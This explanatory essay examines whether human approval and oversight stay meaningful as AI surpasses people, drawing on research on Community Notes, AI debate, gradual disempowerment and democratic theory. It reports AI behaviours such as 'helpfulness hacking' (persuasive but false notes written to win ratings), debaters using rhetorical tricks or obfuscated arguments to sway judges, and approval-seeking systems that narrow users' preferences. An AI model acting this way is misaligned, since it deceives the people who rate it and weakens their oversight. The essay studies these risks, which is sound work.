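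Many notes are easier to check than to write. Finding out that a photograph of a flood is six years old may take an hour, while checking a link to the original takes seconds. But a note saying that no study supports some claim is about as hard to check as it was to write, because the rater would have to repeat the search.

Judging a note also takes each person little time, but the total across all raters can be large. If a note takes thirty minutes to write and one minute to rate, thirty ratings take the community as much time as the writing did. Once machines write notes at almost no cost, raters' time is the scarce resource.

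Li and colleagues propose using each rating to improve future notes as well as to help decide the current one. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, a model learns to predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft. The software turns those predictions into an expected i_n and rewards the AI writer for raising it. This also trains the writer to win approval, which helps only to the extent that people approve of true notes.

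### Using AI debate to help raters

Irving and colleagues propose having two AIs debate claims that people can't check alone, with a human as the judge. Each AI tries to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The paper's central claim is that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

A debate can also shrink a dispute until a person can settle it. Suppose one AI tells the tenants' association that 1,024 invoices for building work add up to £300,000, and a second AI disputes the total. The first has to give a subtotal for each half of the pile, and the second names the half whose subtotal is wrong. They split that half again, and after ten steps they are arguing about a single invoice, which a tenant can read. The tenant checks that each pair of subtotals adds up to the figure above it, but never has to add up the whole pile. Irving and colleagues use this method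 to count prime numbers. In theory, with perfect play, debate lets a limited judge settle questions far beyond what the judge could check directly. They stress that this is an analogy and that whether it works with people has to be tested by experiment.

Those experiments give debate some support. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge disputed claims about COVID-19, each deciding alone. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two AIs argued opposite sides, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with a single AI adviser. The adviser argued for the false answer about half the time, so the comparison shows that debate limits the damage from a misleading adviser, but not that it beats one that is usually right. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49.3% still had it right at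 the end. A rater reading one persuasive note is in much the same position as those judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement on little-known scientific and technical topics, where debate raised the accuracy of people judging alone from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic, and the final figure is still not far above chance. The researchers also combined individual verdicts into small-group votes, which were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when confident members counted for more. Individuals in the same data were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so voting added little to the effect of the debate, and group discussion added nothing.

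Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less, so they are not an obvious replacement for human judges. But several models scored 85% or more before hearing any debate, well above what people scored after one. The comparison is unfair to the people, because half of them started with a false belief and the models probably knew many of the facts from training. Even so, the result weakens the case for human raters if it rests mainly on their accuracy.

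Debaters can also exploit the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues wrote debates about detective stories and gave one side a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved the verdicts of 369 people, each judging one debate alone, 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the effect would probably be smaller against an opponent who could point out the trick.

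An opponent's help has limits too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, which are so tangled that an honest opponent can't efficiently find the flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites tests of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate will therefore have to improve if people are to keep judging increasingly capable machines.

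### The risks that the proposal's authors name

Li and colleagues warn that their own plan could fail through "helpfulness hacking," in which models trained for high ratings learn to write notes that are persuasive but false. They expect this to get worse as models improve, because a capable model can assemble what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim. Their main remedy is debate, in which one AI attacks a note's sources and logic and another defends them. They also suggest adjusting the bridging algorithm, which X tuned on human writing, so that polish doesn't count for more than substance.

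Another risk is that human writers become discouraged when machines produce thousands of well-researched notes. Li and colleagues worry that raters might then leave too, which would be more serious because the plan can survive without human writers but not without human raters. They propose AI "co-pilots" that help volunteers research and draft notes. However, these tools could make human notes sound like machine notes. This would add to the sameness that Li and colleagues also warn about, since models may settle on one bland style to please both camps. They suggest also rewarding models for trying new styles and approaches, but this would conflict with rewarding them for expected approval.

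The plan also assumes that the raters are real people giving honest opinions. Li and colleagues want platforms to verify that each account belongs to a different person, limit any one account's influence and detect groups that coordinate their ratings. X already has some defences of this kind, including a check for cliques of raters, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026).

Overload is harder to fix without weakening the rule that people decide. If models write more notes than volunteers can rate, Li and colleagues would have software group near-identical notes and send raters a small, varied selection. This saves raters time, but the software would reject the notes it leaves out before any person has judged them. They would also reuse notes that people have already approved when the same claim appears in other posts. A note could then appear on a thousand posts after one set of ratings,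 and for most of those posts nobody would have judged whether it belongs there. Li and colleagues leave open whether an AI could make small edits to a reused note by itself or only suggest them. They also ask whether users should be able to vote down a match without voting down the note, which would let people decide whether the note fits the post, provided enough of them noticed the mismatch.

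## The case that human approval becomes empty as machines improve

Li and colleagues' plan for Community Notes works only as long as volunteers rate carefully and their ratings decide what readers see. Sceptics expect both conditions to fail as machines improve, even if nobody changes the rules. They argue that once machines are the better judges, overriding them seems likely to make decisions worse. People who rarely override a machine lose the skill to object through lack of practice. Organisations that still wait for human approval fall behind those that don't. Eventually, in the sceptics' view, people still vote but their votes make little difference.

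Any of these steps could fail, and the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers have studied skill loss in individuals and argued about influence in whole societies, but they seem to have paid little attention to groups that pool their judgement.

### Why overriding a better judge looks like a mistake

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that people will hand more decisions to AI as it gets smarter, until deciding for themselves and getting a worse result seems illogical. Suppose, for example, that tenants choosing between two roofing firms pick the better one 80% of the time, an AI picks it 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The tenants and the AI will disagree in 23% of cases, and the AI will be right in 83% of those. If the AI improves to 99%, it will be right in 96% of disagreements. A treasurer reviewing the records would then see that overriding the AI had nearly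 always been a mistake, and would struggle to defend doing it again.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect something similar in politics. Politicians might still officially make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

This step holds only if the decision has a right answer, the machine is more accurate than people at finding it, and people know that it is. Tests of AI systems can check whether the machine is more accurate on many tasks, but they can't determine whether the tenants should prefer a cheap roof or a durable one. Experiments are needed to find out how often people actually defer to a more accurate machine.

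### Losing the skill to object

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of lost skill in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are poorly prepared to step in when it matters most.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising an AI agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires. The studies they review link prolonged use of automation to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests, and become less familiar with the code they are supposed to review. Beginners may be worse off, since they might never learn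 to do the task themselves.

The loss could start before machines can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to take over.

This is the best-measured step in the argument, but the measurements concern individuals, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's paper is a review and an argument rather than an experiment. It cites an early finding that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity, but that doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability. The sceptics' case requires a loss of skill large enough that reviewers would miss bad proposals they once would have caught.

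Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. This is a good reply when someone is supervising an agent through a long task. It is less convincing for a Community Notes rater, who reads a finished text and checks its links, much like someone using a search engine.

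Poor supervision can also make AI systems worse, because developers often train them on people's approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired reviewers approve anything fluent, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Li and colleagues' proposal to train AI note writers on predicted ratings has the same weakness. If volunteers became less careful, the AI writers would learn to meet their lower standards, and approval rates might not fall.

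### Competition from organisations that don't wait

Even if people keep their skills, organisations may stop waiting for their judgement. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind firms that let AI make decisions about investments and supplies. An AI can work around the clock, and a firm can copy it for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues quote a study of such rivalry in which MacInnes and others conclude that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

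*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, argues that the pressure will begin before machines work alone, because people will first have to compete with teams that combine a person and an AI. If those teams win because they are faster or cheaper, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even with a human involved throughout.

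This step of the argument holds only if waiting for human approval does serious harm and rivals are free not to wait. That describes a trading firm, but not a tenants' association, which has no competitors and can usually put off a roof repair for another week. Community Notes is in between, because a correction does less good once most readers have seen the post.

A law could make everyone wait for human approval. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Countries that refused such limits might also end up with the strongest economies and the least powerful citizens. This argument from incentives is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how strong the pressure is.

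### Keeping the vote but losing the influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people steer institutions explicitly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also respond to people because they need them to function, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that, for the state, this implicit pressure matters more than the explicit kind.

A government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in the police and army, so it has reasons to educate them and not to provoke them too far. Its officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. If AI systems produced most of the tax revenue and did most of the official and security work, the government would lose much less by ignoring citizens. Elections and oversight board meetings could continue, but voters and boards would have little control over the systems that carried out policy.

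On a city's online deliberation platform, residents would in this case still vote on the budget, but the council would have less and less to lose by working around the result. Residents would keep their formal authority, but their decisions would lose their effect. Residents could also lose the ability to understand the rules if machines drafted ones too complicated for anyone to follow unaided.

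The closest historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can become more independent of their citizens, who take less part in politics, while rulers use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remains one, so dependence on citizens can't be the whole explanation. Kulveit and colleagues' account suggests a possible reply. Even an oil state needs people as officials, police and soldiers, whereas AI might replace them too. Past cases would then understate the danger, but none could confirm the prediction.

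People might not notice the change. In what the paper calls "relative disempowerment", people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks, and ordinary economic statistics look excellent. "Absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet basic needs, would be obvious, but by then they might have little power left to respond.

Labour's share of national income in the United States has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to 2024 data that Kulveit and colleagues cite. On that measure, the process they describe had not yet begun. They also propose new measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that, at least for military AI, the idea still needs a framework that clearly defines it. Until then, it will be hard to measure.

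Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that institutions will treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck, and that each time they bypass it, people become less able to deliberate. In his simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures depend on the rates he assumed, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. His proposal to require slow human deliberation on major decisions, simply to keep people in practice, is more useful.

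### How an obedient AI can narrow people's choices

People might lose control even if every AI did exactly what they wanted. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI built to satisfy human intentions can change those intentions. People with simple, predictable wishes are easier to satisfy, so a system that seeks approval could gain more of it by simplifying what people want. The people affected might not notice that they had lost control, because they could still feel in control.

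In their simulation, a person chooses among four options with the same average reward, and the value the person places on each option drifts at random. Over 10,000 choices, all four remain in use. The researchers then add an AI that recommends whichever option it estimates the person values most and slightly raises that option's value to the person. Each nudge is 1/200 the size of the random influence, but eventually one option crowds out the rest.

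The nudges matter because they consistently favour the leading option. Ten thousand random pushes, each as likely to go up as down, typically leave a value about 100 pushes (the square root of 10,000) from where it started. Ten thousand nudges in one direction, each 1/200 the size of a push, add up to 50 pushes. An influence too small to notice in any single choice therefore becomes comparable to the combined effect of all the random pushes.

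The simulation assumes that recommendations change what people value, so it can't show that they do. *Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence that people miss such changes. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it found conversations with the AI model Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions moved further from reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably. Both the simulation and these findings concern individuals. In a group, the equivalent danger is an AI that drafts each ballot from what members approved last time. Every ballot could accurately reflect their current preferences while the range of options kept shrinking.

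Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to protect people's future options as a separate aim from winning their approval. They define a person's agency as the total value of the worthwhile goals still open to that person. A large gain on one goal could hide the loss of others, so when a goal declines in value, they multiply its remaining value by a penalty factor. This formula fails when a goal disappears altogether, because zero times any factor is still zero. If three goals worth 10, 6 and 6 become worth 25, 0 and 0, the total rises from 22 to 25 despite the penalty. Subtracting the losses would fix this, giving 25 − 12 = 13.

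A larger problem is who would do the calculation. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to judge the effects on human agency, because people can't foresee them. That might preserve people's options, but it would also leave machines to make another judgement that people can't check.

### Replies to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a published reply to Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably acts as people want, might handle hard problems better and even increase people's effective control. If so, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake.

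Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each AI is not enough, because every system could follow its instructions while the companies and governments giving them drifted away from what most people want. Mitelut and colleagues add that someone would have to decide whether AI may take over nearly all human agency, and they doubt that this could ever be completely safe. These are good answers to the claim that a handover would be safe, but they don't show that it would be harmful. That claim also doesn't refute the sceptics' main prediction, since even if people benefited from a handover, their approval would still decide very little.

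The same reply suggests that society can deal with the problems as they emerge. People might notice an AI takeover or a coup too late, but a gradual process gives them time to react. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful because problems in one part of society can spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use some of that money to lobby against rules that would stop them. If the state instead taxes AI and supports those who lose their jobs, it gains economic power over citizens it no longer depends on. The reply is strongest where someone measures the loss early, as an organisation can do with its reviewers' skills, and weaker for political influence, which has no agreed measure.

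People might also keep their influence by owning the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. One example can't settle whether ownership would be enough, but it shows that owning a great deal at the start doesn't guarantee lasting power.

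A commenter on the LessWrong post *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible AI is, roughly, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Being able to reverse course would be very valuable, but people would still need the skill to see when a correction was necessary, and a company or government that profited from the system would need a reason to make one.

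Other critics question the argument's structure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone doesn't prove disempowerment, because people may keep real decision rights and the ability to replace the system. Each step towards a permanent loss needs its own evidence. They are right, and the step from reduced influence to permanently lost influence has the least evidence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long stall would weaken them, but human approval of a particular kind of decision could become empty as soon as machines were good enough at that decision, even if they never improved again.

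### What pooling many people changes

Averaging doesn't remove the mistakes the sceptics describe, because members make the same mistakes when they all rely on the same machine or have lost the same skill. Voting can make a loss of skill more damaging. Suppose 101 people vote on a bad proposal, and each independently has a 60% chance of recognising that it is bad. The majority will reject it about 98% of the time. If lack of practice cuts each person's chance to 45%, the majority will reject it only about 16% of the time.

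Pooling doesn't relieve competitive pressure either, since consulting 100 people usually takes longer than consulting one. It also doesn't restore the influence of a vote that institutions can safely ignore, because an electorate is already a large pool. Kulveit and colleagues recommend faster and more representative democratic processes, along with forecasting tools such as conditional prediction markets. But they doubt that giving people more direct power would be enough, since a direct democracy, for example, might leave the state more exposed to harmful shifts in culture.

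If connected groups could stay more accurate than machines, as Rosenberg hopes, overriding a machine would no longer look like a mistake. If they can't, pooling judgments probably helps most with the loss of skill, because group members can take turns working without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. A single reviewer would have to interrupt AI-assisted work to stay in practice. A group of 500 could have 50 members judge without AI each month, so that everyone got a turn every ten months while the other 450 kept using it.

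If the group averaged those 50 judgements with the other 450, the 50 would rarely change the result. It could instead compare the two sets and delay the decision whenever they differed sharply, which would give the people still in practice a real chance to stop a bad proposal.

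## The case that authority does not depend on being the better judge

People who hold the fourth position think a group can rightly keep a decision even when an AI is right more often, much as a patient may refuse an operation that every doctor recommends. The doctors' greater knowledge doesn't entitle them to operate anyway. The sceptics argue that a treasurer can't defend overriding an AI that is right in 96% of disagreements, but that matters only if the right to decide belongs to whoever is right most often.

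Political philosophers developed this argument before today's AI. They were arguing against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, and most of them had human experts in mind. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) sets out the case for epistocracy in three steps: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule. Many democrats reply that there are no true answers, or that knowledge of them is evenly spread. The second reply would be hard to defend if machines came to know better than everyone. The philosopher David Estlund avoids this problem by denying that those who know the answers should therefore rule.

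### The boss objection

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognizing them. He denies that this gives those people authority, which he defines as the moral power to require others to act by commanding them. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and answers it with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

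Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund argues instead that a claim to rule must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Qualified points of view exclude those of the crazy and the vicious but include those of many people who are simply mistaken. Even if the pope knows God's will, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In a Cato Unbound (2006) exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund applied the test to a proposal to give economists more votes. He had to show only that a reasonable citizen could doubt that economists have better judgement, not that they are wrong about policy.

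Better machines could weaken this part of the argument. People can reasonably doubt an economist more easily than they can doubt software that correctly predicted whether the roof would leak in 990 of 1,000 buildings. But such a record covers only facts, so the boss objection is strongest on questions of value.

Estlund thinks accuracy matters to authority. If only fairness mattered, he argues, a coin flip would do as well as an election, since everyone would have equal influence by having none. He takes the jury as his model. Even if a verdict is wrong, a jailer must not free a convict he privately believes innocent, and neighbours must not punish someone the jury acquitted. But verdicts would not have this authority if trials were no more accurate than chance. A group's procedure therefore has to be more accurate than a coin flip and the most accurate of those acceptable to people of all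 qualified views, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate procedure there is.

This is a low bar, but people could still fall below it. The 101 out-of-practice voters in the sceptics' case would pass a bad proposal about 84% of the time, which is much worse than a coin flip. On Estlund's account, they would lose their claim to authority because they had become poor judges, regardless of how good the machine was. He also does not rely on adding more voters to make the group reliable. If 1,000 people are each right 51% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time, and with 10,000 people it is right about 98% of the time. But Estlund warns that people with shared prejudices can easily do worse than chance.

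The philosopher Jason Brennan offers a different criticism. In a passage that Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reproduces, he agrees that a nutritionist may not force a diet on him, however good it would be for him, but he argues for epistocracy on the grounds that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others. A better machine doesn't make jurors less competent, so this argument doesn't automatically justify giving the machine their job. But the machine might raise the standard of competence, much as a surgeon becomes negligent if she ignores a far safer technique, even if she is as skilled as before. A wrongly convicted defendant could fairly complain that the court had a more accurate method and refused to use it. The boss objection is therefore stronger when tenants choose their own roof than when a jury decides someone else's freedom.

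### Equality that people can see

Caplan objects in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason to be in charge than "because there are more of us". That would be a strong reply if majorities ruled only because they were larger, but Thomas Christiano gives a different reason for equal votes.

In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) argues that people need common laws even though they disagree about justice and each judges it from limited experience and with biases. Equal votes let them decide on those laws in a way that everyone, including those who lose, can see treats them as equals. He calls this public equality. An autocrat who happened to produce just outcomes wouldn't achieve it, because people with no say would have good reason to think their interests counted for less. Giving extra votes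 to the most competent would fail too, because people would disagree along partisan lines about who was competent.

Christiano is writing about human rulers, and an AI model, unlike them, has no flat of its own in the building to favour. But someone has to choose the model, its instructions and what counts as a good result, and tenants on different floors may disagree about all three. A ground-floor tenant can see that she has one vote, like everyone else, but she would have no easy way to check a supplier's claim that the model had weighed everyone's interests equally.

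There is also a practical reason to let people take part. Trivedi and colleagues argue that shared arrangements work only while their participants accept them, and that people resist or withdraw once they see an arrangement as illegitimate.

Christiano sets limits on public equality. He says a majority loses its authority if it takes away some people's votes, basic liberties or economic minimum. He also accepts some inequality of power. In his view, representative government is less equal than direct democracy but so much more effective that even the least powerful citizen gains control over society. The same reasoning could support giving work to machines if everyone ended up with more control, but not if the results improved while people had less say.

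### Rule by systems that people can't follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher extends Estlund's concern from experts to software. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions, even if people remain formally in charge. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in the procedure and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the algorithms decide well.

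Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. Software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated goods end up side by side, and workers find them by following a route the software plots. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find their way around without the software. He thinks knowing the purpose isn't enough when a system has coercive power. If an algorithm picks out a taxpayer for investigation, she should be able to examine and challenge the factors it used, though she needn't understand every detail.

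Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, which could catch tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, so the loss of human understanding has to be weighed against the gains. This is a weaker defence of human authority than Christiano's, because a large enough improvement in results could outweigh that loss, and Danaher doesn't say how large it would have to be.

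### Ends for people, means for machines

Christiano combines equal votes with expertise by dividing the work. Citizens choose a society's aims and how to trade them off, and experts find ways to achieve them. Brennan, in Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2017), describes this as letting voters vote on values but not on policies. Citizens choose the aims because people have no agreed way to identify an expert on them.

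Suppose the tenants decide that each extra year a roof lasts is worth £2,000. Firm A offers a 15-year roof for £40,000, and firm B a 25-year roof for £54,000. The ten extra years are worth £20,000 to the tenants and cost £14,000, so an AI that follows their instructions hires firm B. If they had valued each year at £1,000, it would have hired firm A, so the choice depends on the tenants' figure even though the AI makes the comparison.

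This division fails when the choice of means also decides the end. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) notes that AI systems can turn need into a predicted cost, and merit into a score, before anyone decides a case. Suppose a council tells its software to house the neediest families first, and the software measures need by how much each family is predicted to cost public services. One family lives in a car but has never asked for help, so its predicted cost is £3,000 a year. Another lives in a damp flat and sees social workers often, so its predicted cost is £9,000 a year, and it gets the new home. The councillors voted to rank families by need, but the software ranked them by cost because of a measure that the engineer who chose it may have considered a technical detail.

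An AI agent can also decide ends when it plans the steps towards a goal. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) imagines a commander who tells an agent to maintain air superiority over a sector. The agent divides the order into tasks such as surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, and it reorders them when a new aircraft appears on radar, without waiting for a person. If it put interception ahead of identification, it would accept a higher risk of attacking the wrong aircraft, though the commander never decided how much risk was acceptable. Davidovic argues that human judgement becomes ineffectual where such agents operate. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted them, so her argument rests on how the agents work rather than on a record of failures.

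Christiano's requirement that citizens set trade-offs as well as aims would prevent only some of these problems, because nobody can list every trade-off in advance and people often learn what they want by looking at the options. A tenant may not know that she would like a roof garden until a firm offers one. Ji makes a similar point about choosing a career, where AI can make one future seem realistic and others remote before the person has settled what she values.

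The division of ends and means can still work if new trade-offs go back to the people who set the aims. But someone has to notice when a trade-off arises, and if the machine does that, it also controls which questions people get to answer.

### The power to contest and reverse

Another version of the view is that people can hold authority through the institutions around a machine, without approving each of its decisions. In 2018 the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan proposed "society in the loop", which extends the idea of a human in the loop to a whole society. The public would settle trade-offs between groups, such as how a driverless car should divide risk between passengers and pedestrians, and then monitor whether the machines complied.

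On this view, people exercise agency by setting goals and by contesting and reversing results. A tenants' association could let an AI book every repair under £500 if the association published the bookings, heard complaints each month and could end the arrangement by a vote. The tenants would be able to stop the AI but would not approve each booking. A member who could correct her AI delegate would be in a similar position.

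Danaher describes a proposal by Crawford and Schultz for how people could contest an algorithm's result. People would learn when an algorithm had targeted them, examine its evidence and logic at a hearing, and be able to appeal to an impartial adjudicator.

Ji argues that research on human oversight usually focuses on the judge, doctor, caseworker or recruiter who uses the AI, and neglects the person whose case it is. In the housing example, a caseworker could carefully review the software's list while the family in the car had no chance to question it. Methods of "recourse" do address the people affected, for example by telling a refused borrower what would have to change for the lender to approve the loan. But Ji thinks they start too late, because they take the lender's test for granted. The same concern applies to group decisions, since the people who vote are often not the ones who live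 with the result.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use AI, and on their relationships with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. A focus on one person and one machine misses these relationships. Professionals who get confident answers from AI may stop asking colleagues for advice. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted those models. A caseworker who consults software instead of a colleague may therefore hear fewer objections. Banks bases her theory on research into how professionals work together and doesn't test whether closer relationships help people catch more mistakes. Still, her theory suggests that a group has an advantage over a lone reviewer, as long as its members keep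 talking to each other.

Appeals correct only the mistakes that someone notices and pursues. Suppose a council uses an AI to make 1,000 housing decisions, and it gets 50 wrong, each harming a different family. If one in five of those families appeals, and four in five appeals succeed, the council corrects eight mistakes and leaves 42. The families with the least time and money may be the least likely to appeal. Appeals can also come too late when a decision can't be undone, as with a military strike, whereas a council can still offer a family another flat.

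### Authority without understanding

If people can't tell which decisions were bad, a right to reverse them is of little use, and their authority is only nominal. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) describes this worry about democracy in general, comparing citizens who know nothing about the issues to children in the driver's seat of a car who can't drive and have no idea where to go.

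The usual reply is an analogy with government ministers. A health minister can approve a vaccine programme without knowing how to run a clinical trial, and few people would conclude that the scientists are in charge. Christiano likewise argues that people get what they want from doctors and mechanics whose work they don't understand.

Christiano once thought it was enough for citizens to choose the aims and for experts to pursue them faithfully. The philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable confidence that experts are doing so, and a way to respond when that confidence fails. He thinks citizens can have both without becoming experts themselves, because solidarity, overlapping knowledge, competition and sanctions can alert them when experts go badly wrong. In the minister's case, some of her advisers share her party's aims. Her officials know enough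 science to question the scientists, and she knows enough to question her officials. Rival researchers and opposition parties gain by exposing a bad study, and an adviser who hides one can lose his job.

Some of these safeguards carry over to machines. Competition still helps if the machines make different mistakes. Two advisers who are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, are both wrong in only 0.25% of cases, but two models trained on much the same data might share most of their errors. Sanctions can fall on the company that supplies the model if its customers can trace a failure to it and switch to another supplier. Solidarity is harder to establish because an AI, unlike a party's economist, doesn't have to live under the policies it recommends.

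Overlapping knowledge is the hardest to preserve, because it needs people who know nearly as much as the adviser they are checking. Danaher expects human review of algorithms would mostly give power to the few people who understood them, replacing rule by algorithms (algocracy) with rule by the knowledgeable (epistocracy). One objection is that people already defer to experts. Danaher answers that this is a compromise worth improving on, and that data mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. The gap can also make equal votes misleading. If only two members of an association could interpret the AI's records, they would have far more influence than their votes suggested.

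If no human expert could follow the machine's reasoning, any warning of a mistake would have to come from other machines or from the results. Results are good enough for a small roof repair, because any tenant can see a leak and the association can hire someone else. They are much less useful when failures are rare, take twenty years to appear or can't be undone. For decisions like those, the comparison with ministers holds only while people independent of the machine's supplier understand enough to object and the group has good reason to believe them.

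## Whether people still improve the answer when machines are more accurate

A group with the right to decide may still want to know whether its judgement improves the answer. Even when a machine is more accurate, the group can correct some of its errors if the two make different mistakes. How much weight the group's judgement should get depends on how large its errors are and how far the machine shares them. Bates and Granger worked out the arithmetic in a 1969 paper on combining forecasts.

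### The best weight for a crowd

Suppose the tenants want to know how many years a new roof will last. A machine estimates A years, the tenants' guesses average H years, and the association reports a mixture, (1 − w)A + wH, where w is the weight on the tenants. If neither source runs consistently high or low, the average squared error of the mixture is

(1 − w)²σa² + w²σh² + 2w(1 − w)ρσaσh

Here σa and σh are the typical errors (standard deviations) of the machine and the crowd. Their correlation, ρ, is 0 if the two sets of errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. Plotted against w, the expression is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

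w = (σa² − ρσaσh) / (σa² + σh² − 2ρσaσh)

Say the tenants' average is typically off by two years (σh = 2) and ρ is 0.2. The table shows what happens as the machine improves.

| Machine's typical error (years) | Best weight on the crowd | Error of the best mixture | Error of a 50–50 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.06 |

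When the machine is as accurate as the tenants, each should get half the weight, and combining their estimates helps a lot. When the machine's error is half the tenants', including the tenants still reduces the error, but only by about two weeks. At a quarter of the tenants' error, the improvement is about six hours. The tenants' weight reaches zero when σa = ρσh, where σa is the machine's error, σh is the tenants' error, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. Here that happens when the machine's error is 0.4 years. Below that error, the tenants' weight turns slightly negative, so the best estimate moves a little away from theirs.

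Giving people a generous share out of politeness can make the answer worse than the machine's alone. The last column shows the weight above which this happens, which is twice the best weight because the curve is symmetrical. That limit is 0.29 when the machine is off by a year, but less than 0.03 when it is off by six months.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, build on the same idea and put it in a form that is easier to check against records. A second forecast is useful if its disagreement with the first tends to point towards the truth. They tested this on 4,974 resolved questions where the language models were the less accurate source, the reverse of the case this section considers. The best model's squared error was about 25% higher than that of the existing forecast, which came from a market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. Adding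 the models still cut the existing forecast's error by 3.35%. This shows that a clearly less accurate source can improve a forecast, and the same mathematics applies when that source is a person.

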